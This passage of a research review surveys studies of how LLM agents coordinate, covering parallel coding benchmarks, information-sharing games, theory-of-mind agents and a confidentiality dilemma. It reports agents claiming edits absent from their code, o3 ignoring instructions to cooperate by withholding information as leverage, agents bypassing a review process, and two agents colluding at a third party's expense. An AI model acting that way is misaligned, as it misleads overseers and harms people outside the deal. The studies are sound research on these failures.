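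In one failed pair, each agent had to add an option to a function that sorts items into groups. One option controlled whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same group, and the other reversed the order. The agents exchanged ten messages totalling over 3,000 words, nearly all about which lines each would edit. They coordinated the location of their edits but not how the code should behave. The first agent made the function ignore capitalization by default, the second reported that it distinguished capitals by default, and neither noticed the conflict.

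Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned a cause to each:

- **Wrong expectations (42%).** One agent clearly said what it was doing, but the other carried on as if that work didn't exist.
- **Broken commitments (32%).** An agent didn't do what it had promised, or reported work that wasn't in its code.
- **Poor communication (26%).** Agents left questions unanswered or failed to pass on what their partner needed to know.

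The two largest groups differ by only five runs, so their order is uncertain. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) also lists wrong assumptions about other agents and failed communication as separate risks. The distinction is useful because clearer messages can't fix the first kind of failure. In those runs, the partner had received the stated intention and didn't use it.

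Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes an agent that warned its partner the merge would fail if they both added the same piece of code. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including that piece. Hao Zhu, one of the researchers, had expected agents that speak English to coordinate more closely, but found that their fluency often hid failures instead of resolving them.

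Broken commitments are hard to catch because each agent works on its own copy of the code. In one run, an agent promised to put a check at the start of a function and later reported that it had done so. The check was missing from the merged code, and the partner had no way to find out earlier. An agent could make such claims verifiable by pasting the new lines into its message.

When an agent stated a plan in its first turn, 29% of runs ended in conflicting edits, compared with 52% otherwise. Runs without conflicts also had about two planning messages for every question, while runs with conflicts had 1.3. Khatua and colleagues think this is because agents that are already struggling tend to ask more questions. These are correlations, so they don't show that asking is useless. But a question that the partner ignores uses up a message and achieves nothing, and one planning message can make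 several questions unnecessary.

### Agreeing on the task, disagreeing on intent

Chen and colleagues, whose CollabSim agents answered questions after every action, also measured how similar the agents' answers were in meaning, with a score of 1 for equivalent answers. Besides playing the investment game, the agents traded shapes to fill orders, chose a candidate after each receiving different facts, and worked in pairs in which a guide described a route for a follower to draw.

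| Task | State of the task | What partners intend | Own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment game | 0.893 | 0.889 | 0.902 |
| Choosing a candidate | 0.912 | 0.856 | 0.889 |
| Trading shapes | 0.881 | 0.855 | 0.868 |
| Drawing a route | 0.840 | 0.787 | 0.764 |

Agents agreed less about partners' intentions than about the state of the task in all four cases. The gap was negligible in the investment game, where everyone has the same two choices. It was largest, at 0.05 to 0.06, when agents chose a candidate or drew a route, tasks in which each agent has private information. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents find it particularly hard to agree on intent when they must infer it from partial information.

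The measure supports this only weakly. In the route task, the guide and the follower each describe what the other is trying to do, so two correct answers should differ. A better test would compare the guide's account of the follower's intention with the follower's stated plan.

The route task gives more direct evidence about telling a partner what to do and watching the partner's progress. In one failed run, a guide using Llama 4 told the follower to continue south to a stone wall without checking whether the follower could identify it. A short question would have exposed the problem. When guides could watch the follower draw the route, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.98, since a guide that sees the line go wrong can correct it without asking. Two of the other three models also improved, but Qwen3.6 fell from 0.52 to 0.23. When the prompt told agents to keep track of their teammates,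 watching the drawing helped Qwen3.6 too, raising its accuracy from 0.32 to 0.56.

### How large the gap is with later models

CooperBench's agents used models from 2025, but newer models still perform much worse when they work in parallel. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 tasks. In "contradictory" tasks, both agents need to change the same code in ways that clash. For example, one has to make a sorting command ignore capitalization, the other has to make it sort in descending order, and each rewrites the command. In "complementary" tasks, the agents' code has to fit together. This fails if, say, one agent's function returns a list and the other's code expects a dictionary.

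| Condition | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, told that a partner exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, able to send messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, best messaging set-up | 32% | 77% |
| Two at once, each given the partner's request | 56% | 83% |

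Six combinations of open-weight models and agent software showed the same pattern. Their average results fell from 60% to 19% on contradictory tasks and from 72% to 53% on complementary ones.

The set-up in the last row acts as an oracle for the partner's goal. Measured against it, ordinary messaging captured 10% of the possible gain on contradictory tasks and 23% on complementary ones. The best messaging set-up, which required agents to announce and reconcile each change, captured 40% and 77%. An agent could get this benefit without an oracle by sending its partner its own instructions word for word before starting, if it is allowed to share them.

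Knowing the partner's request helped largely because the agents then decided who would write the disputed code. They did this in 85% of conversations on contradictory tasks, and those runs succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. In 15% of conversations, one agent withdrew and the other did everything, which gets the code written but without the agents working in parallel.

Unlike Khatua and colleagues' agents, these agents had to check for messages themselves. Their communication was weaker in timing and follow-through than in content. They left about a third of the messages unread, and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. Most conversations were about the right piece of code, and over half reached a concrete agreement.

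More information about the partner could also do harm. When agents worked in turn, the second agent always saw the existing code, but only some agents also saw a history of who had changed what. Agents with this history overwrote their partner's work in 30% of handovers, compared with 15% for agents without it. They often seemed to infer, wrongly, that the partner's edits were failed attempts at their own task. Agents without the history mostly avoided this mistake.

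Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Relic* that binding rules can close the gap between pairs and single agents. On 47 CooperBench tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, one agent succeeded 26 times and an ordinary pair 13 times. A pair in a system that enforces shared working rules, such as requiring a review before a merge, succeeded 28 times. The two-task lead over the single agent could easily be chance, but the pair no longer did worse than one agent. Du and colleagues also excluded 183 of CooperBench's 652 tasks as broken, so its original percentages probably understate what both single agents and pairs can do.

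The gap with current models therefore depends heavily on the task and the set-up. It ranges from about a third of a single agent's success to about three quarters when unaware agents work in parallel, and can disappear when software enforces the coordination. The newest models may do better, but general ability doesn't guarantee it. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested whether agents would use a shared store of notes without being told to. It reports that GPT-6 Astra coordinated in all 50 runs and the much smaller GPT-5 nano in 45 of 49, while a Google Pro model never did. The models differed mainly in whether they wrote notes, rather than whether they read them.

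### What no partner could infer

Some facts can't be inferred. If one programmer renames a function while another is writing code that calls it, nothing in the second programmer's copy reveals the new name. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) tested this situation with 12 functions from Django, a widely used web framework. When GPT-5.5 didn't know about the change, its code worked alone but failed after the merge in 105 of 108 runs. An accurate message describing the change prevented the failure in 89 of 108 runs. In a related test with artificial functions, such messages averaged only about 130 tokens.

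Agents that can see each other's changes as they happen may still need to exchange messages. *AgentRoom* (2026) found that agents with a live shared workspace ended up with the same text but not the same intentions, and did better with an explicit way to coordinate. Similarly, in PARTNR, sharing knowledge about objects made some teams faster but hardly changed how often they succeeded.

Most changes don't need an announcement. Xia and colleagues also had agents redo 417 pairs of real Django changes that touched the same files, and only one of 834 runs produced a clash. But human reviewers had already approved the original changes, so they had probably removed most conflicts. It is still unknown how often parallel agents clash before anyone reviews their work.

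## Does understanding a partner lead agents to help it?

Most of the experiments described so far gave the whole team one reward, which builds willingness to help into the problem. Without a shared reward, a programmer may know that a colleague needs the new name of a function and still not send it. An agent helps only if it knows what its partner needs, is able to provide it and chooses to do so:

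$$P(\text{help}) = P(\text{knows}) \times P(\text{able} \mid \text{knows}) \times P(\text{willing} \mid \text{knows and able}).$$

Suppose a cook notices 60% of the times its partner needs a pan, can pass the pan in 90% of those cases, and is willing to in 30% of the cases where it can. It then helps 16% of the time. Perfect inference would raise this only to 27%, because the cook's ability and willingness to help would not change. If its inference stayed the same but its willingness rose to 90%, it would help 49% of the time.

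Inferring a partner's intent can still indirectly affect an agent's willingness to help. A cook may be more inclined to help if it learns that its partner is struggling, but it may ask for something in return if it learns that the partner badly needs the pan.

### When helping is free

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested agents' willingness to help in a setting where they have almost nothing to infer. Ten copies of a language model work for 20 rounds in a simulated company. There are 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with its own set. Each agent always has two tasks, each needing four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as it likes.

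Sending a piece is free, and the sender keeps its copy. Each finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, so sending doesn't change the sender's own earnings. But every agent's prompt includes an instruction to cooperate and maximize the system's overall revenue. An agent that follows this instruction should answer every request.

The best policy is to request every missing piece, answer every request and submit each task once it is complete. A task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each at a time should finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A simple program that followed this policy finished 204.

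To tell whether agents were unable to help or were withholding help, Yadav and colleagues automated each half of the exchange in turn. In one condition, a program sent all the requests, so the agents only had to answer them and submit tasks. In the other, a program truthfully answered every request, so the agents only had to ask and submit. The table gives the number of finished tasks as a share of 204.

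| Model | Agents ask and answer | Program asks | Program answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| OpenAI o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI o3 was one of the stronger models, yet it reached only 17% of the ceiling. It could request information and submit tasks, because it reached 95% when a program supplied the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem, answering requests well but making them poorly.

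Even moderate withholding greatly reduces performance here because a task needs all four pieces. The o3 agents truthfully answered about 60% of requests. If each of four requested pieces arrives with probability 0.6, all four arrive only 13% of the time, although an agent can ask again in the next round.

### Unwilling, or confused?

Yadav and colleagues also searched the private notes that agents wrote before acting. In 39% of its notes, o3 used phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage, and it called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. This is good evidence that o3 treated the exchange as a negotiation, although the rules did not reward negotiating.

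Some of the withholding may have come from a mistaken belief that senders lose the information they send. In one note, o3 planned to wait for replies before sending anything, so that it could "retain what I need". Senders keep their copies, but the prompt describes sending as a way to "transfer" information, which could have suggested otherwise.

The case for deliberate withholding is weaker for o3-mini. Bargaining language appeared in only 0.1% of its notes. It did almost as badly as o3 when a program made the requests, but much better, at 50%, when it made its own. An agent that simply refused to share should have done badly both times. With automatic requests, o3-mini also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had every piece, down from 95%, which is a different failure from withholding. The experiment shows that these models could ask and submit when answers were guaranteed, but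 it doesn't prove that every failure to answer was deliberate.

It also does not establish that stronger models are less cooperative. The correlation between the models' general ability ratings and their results was 0.16, and eight models are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship in either direction. All eight date from 2025 or earlier.

### What made the agents share

Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies. In the first, they added a short protocol to the prompt, telling agents to request what they need, send what others request and submit immediately. In the second, they paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared. In the third, they hid from each agent the other agents' earnings, public system messages and its own earlier notes. The table shows the change in finished tasks.

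| Model | Protocol | Bonus for sharing | Less information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | +83% | +191% | +22% |
| GPT-5 mini | +99% | +75% | +49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78% | +47% | +26% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | +64% | +20% | +114% |
| o3-mini | +25% | +20% | +29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +21% | +10% | +4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6% | −5% | −15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2% | +1% | +1% |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, still only half the ceiling. Yadav and colleagues conclude that protocols help models that lack competence and bonuses help models that lack willingness. The results for o3 fit this well, but GPT-5 mini and o3-mini, which they also class as unwilling, gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. That may be because the protocol explicitly required agents to answer requests, so it addressed willingness as well as skill. GPT-4.1 mini's 114% gain was only a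 rise from 12 tasks to 25.

None of these remedies improved the agents' understanding of what their partners needed, which the partners had already told them.

Willingness to help also varies in newer models. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested five models from 2026 in situations where one agent could help or comfort another. In one situation, Claude Opus 4.8 could give up resources to a fellow agent. The other agent's label affected how often Claude shared, but its actual model had no clear effect. Claude shared 51% of the time with GPT-5.5 labelled "Opus 4.8" and 15% of the time with Opus 4.8 labelled "GPT-5.5".

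Whether agents helped also depended on their roles and on what helping would leave undone. Across three of the models, agents comforted a subordinate after a hostile review in 43% of cases, but a struggling peer in only 14%. When Claude monitored other agents' conversations, it always stepped into a hostile exchange if this left fewer than three other conversations unchecked. It did so less often as that number grew.

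In another test, Claude could help a peer only by abandoning its own task. It kept working on its task when the peer's message expressed little or moderate distress, but nearly always helped when the peer sounded desperate. Recognising a partner's state can therefore make an agent more willing to help. Cassel and colleagues caution that these behaviours don't show whether a model helps out of concern for the other agent or for some other reason.

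### Understanding an opponent

An agent can also use what it infers against the other agent. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built a language-model agent that forms explicit hypotheses about others and tested it in games with shared, opposed and mixed interests. It works in a loop:

1. From its record of past encounters, the model writes a hypothesis about the other agent's strategy, such as "plays rock every time". It also sees its best earlier hypotheses and can refine them.
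2. It predicts the other agent's next move separately under the new hypothesis and the best earlier ones.
3. After the move, each hypothesis earns $r = 1$ if its prediction was right and $r = -1$ if it was wrong. Its value $V$ then changes by

$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V).$$

4. Once a hypothesis has a value of at least 0.7, the agent plans around it. Until then, it uses its latest guess.

If a hypothesis's value starts at 0, four correct predictions in a row raise it to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76, which passes the threshold. One wrong prediction then drops it to 0.23, and it needs three more correct ones to pass the threshold again. The agent can therefore abandon a hypothesis quickly when its opponent changes strategy. Unlike inverse planning, this method doesn't need a list of goals written in advance, but its values aren't probabilities.

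Cross and colleagues compared the agent with PlanReAct, which has the same planning and movement components but no theory-of-mind module. Their published scores give these averages over all the partners or opponents in each game:

| Game | Interests | With the module | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock–paper–scissors, two players | Opposed | 44.9 | 12.8 |
| Rock–paper–scissors, eight players | Opposed | 14.3 | −2.2 |
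| Cooking in a divided kitchen | Shared | 518 | 384 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Mixed | 40.8 | 37.8 |

Points mean different things in each game, so scores are comparable only within a row. The module helped a great deal in both versions of rock–paper–scissors, where players move around a map collecting the resources they will play. An agent that realizes its opponent always plays rock can win every round with paper, and the opponent loses exactly what the agent gains.

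In the kitchen, the module raised the score by 35% on average. With a skilled partner, the score rose from 403 to 628. With a partner who did nothing useful, it rose from 293 to 427, so part of the benefit came from recognising that no help was coming and doing all the work alone. The gain with a semi-skilled partner was too small to distinguish from chance. Two other language-model agents without the module did nearly as well with the useless partner, scoring 384 and 398, but neither came close to 628 with the skilled one.

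In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more in a single round by defecting, but both earn more over time if both cooperate. The module made little difference on average, and a trained reinforcement learning agent scored higher, at 48.8. But the module helped with partners whose cooperation depended on the agent's own. With a tit-for-tat partner, which copies the agent's previous move, the score rose from 42 to 53 because the agent cooperated more consistently and forgave occasional defections. With a partner that cooperated at first and then defected, the score fell from 25 to 21.

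Understanding a partner therefore gives a self-interested agent a reason to cooperate only if the partner would respond to what the agent does. An agent that is sure its partner will always cooperate can earn more by defecting. In other settings, too, understanding others has helped agents both cooperate and compete. ToM2Vec did better as both teammate and eavesdropper in Decrypto, and it may have helped in negotiation. Higher-order reasoning also helped agents beat opponents in competitive games.

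Each score in these comparisons averages only five episodes. In two-player rock–paper–scissors, the full agent also cost about $10 per episode to run, compared with $4 for PlanReAct, so extra computation could explain part of the gain. Cross and colleagues tested the parts of the module separately only in that game, so it is unclear whether checking hypotheses matters as much in the kitchen game.

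### Two agents with the same secret

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) studied agents that share a task but represent people with conflicting wishes. In a simulated company, personal agents must assign four employees to two projects. A search project needs one data scientist and Bob, an engineer. A review project needs the other data scientist and Dan, a product manager. The data scientists, Alice and Carol, both want to avoid Bob because he has repeatedly harassed them. Each has told friends in confidence, but neither has told the other.

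Each woman's agent can read her messages, but its instructions forbid it to reveal what she shared privately. The two women's agents usually both claim the review project. Dan's agent keeps asking for reasons, and both projects can get the people they need only if someone gives way. In 54 of the 70 main runs with open-weight models, no one gave way in time.

In 62 of 82 runs with stricter confidentiality instructions, at least one data scientist's agent considered, correctly, that the other might also be avoiding Bob, but this rarely led the agents to cooperate.

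Agents sometimes failed to help even when they knew for certain what a partner wanted. In another set of runs, Alice and Carol had already told each other that they wouldn't work with Bob. Taraz and colleagues examined 105 of these in which Alice's agent had read that conversation and then wrote to Carol. In 74, the private messages between the two agents contained some cooperative gesture, such as declining to push the other woman onto the search project. In 26, they contained pressure to take the project and no cooperative gesture. One of Alice's agents, which was willing to help only Alice, reasoned that its plan would put Carol with Bob and called this unfortunate, but then said the job requirements made it the only valid arrangement.

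### An agreement that leaves somebody out

The clearest cooperation between agents whose users had not discussed Bob comes from a search of 88 runs, all with the model GLM-5.3-flash. In four of them, the two agents stopped competing and left the decision to Mary, the manager. The four differ in how far each agent considered the other's reasons:

- In two runs, the agents considered that the other woman might be avoiding Bob as well. Each told the other that it had a private reason unrelated to the work, and they agreed to go to Mary together.
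- In one run, Carol's agent briefly considered the possibility but didn't act on it. It offered to involve Mary only if Alice refused to swap projects.
- In one run, neither agent considered it. Both held their positions and separately deferred to Mary.

In one of the two joint agreements, Alice's agent considered pressing Carol in the public channel. It decided against this because Carol would have to give in or explain herself, and she might have her own reasons for avoiding Bob. It sent a private offer instead, and Carol's agent replied that the pairing was a problem for her too. Both agents kept their claims on the review project so that neither woman would end up with Bob by default, and they agreed to put no reasons in writing.

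The agents coordinated skilfully. Each inferred something the other had not said, revealed just enough to confirm it, and protected its user. Their coordination also left the search project without a data scientist and Mary to solve the problem without a written explanation of it.

The example is weak evidence because it comes from four runs with one model, and only two contain a joint agreement. The search project also went without a data scientist in the two less cooperative runs and in most of the main runs, so these results don't show that the agreement caused the vacancy. The agreement made the vacancy a deliberate plan instead of the result of a failure to agree. That plan may also have been the right one, since the alternative was to assign a woman to work with a man who had harassed her.

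The runs do illustrate how cooperation between two agents can harm others. Suppose an agreement gives two agents 3 points each and takes 10 from a third party. The pair gains 6 points, but the group as a whole loses 4. Two agents that understand each other well are more likely to reach this agreement than two that don't, and they learn nothing about the third party from their inferences about each other. Agents also cause such harm through ordinary favours. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) found that agents often bypassed a review process to help each other and sometimes broke things that an absent team relied on.

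A study could miss this kind of harm if it scored only Alice's and Carol's agents. Their joint agreement would look like a success, because both women avoided Bob and their agents stopped arguing. To detect the loss, the study would also have to check whether the search project has a data scientist.
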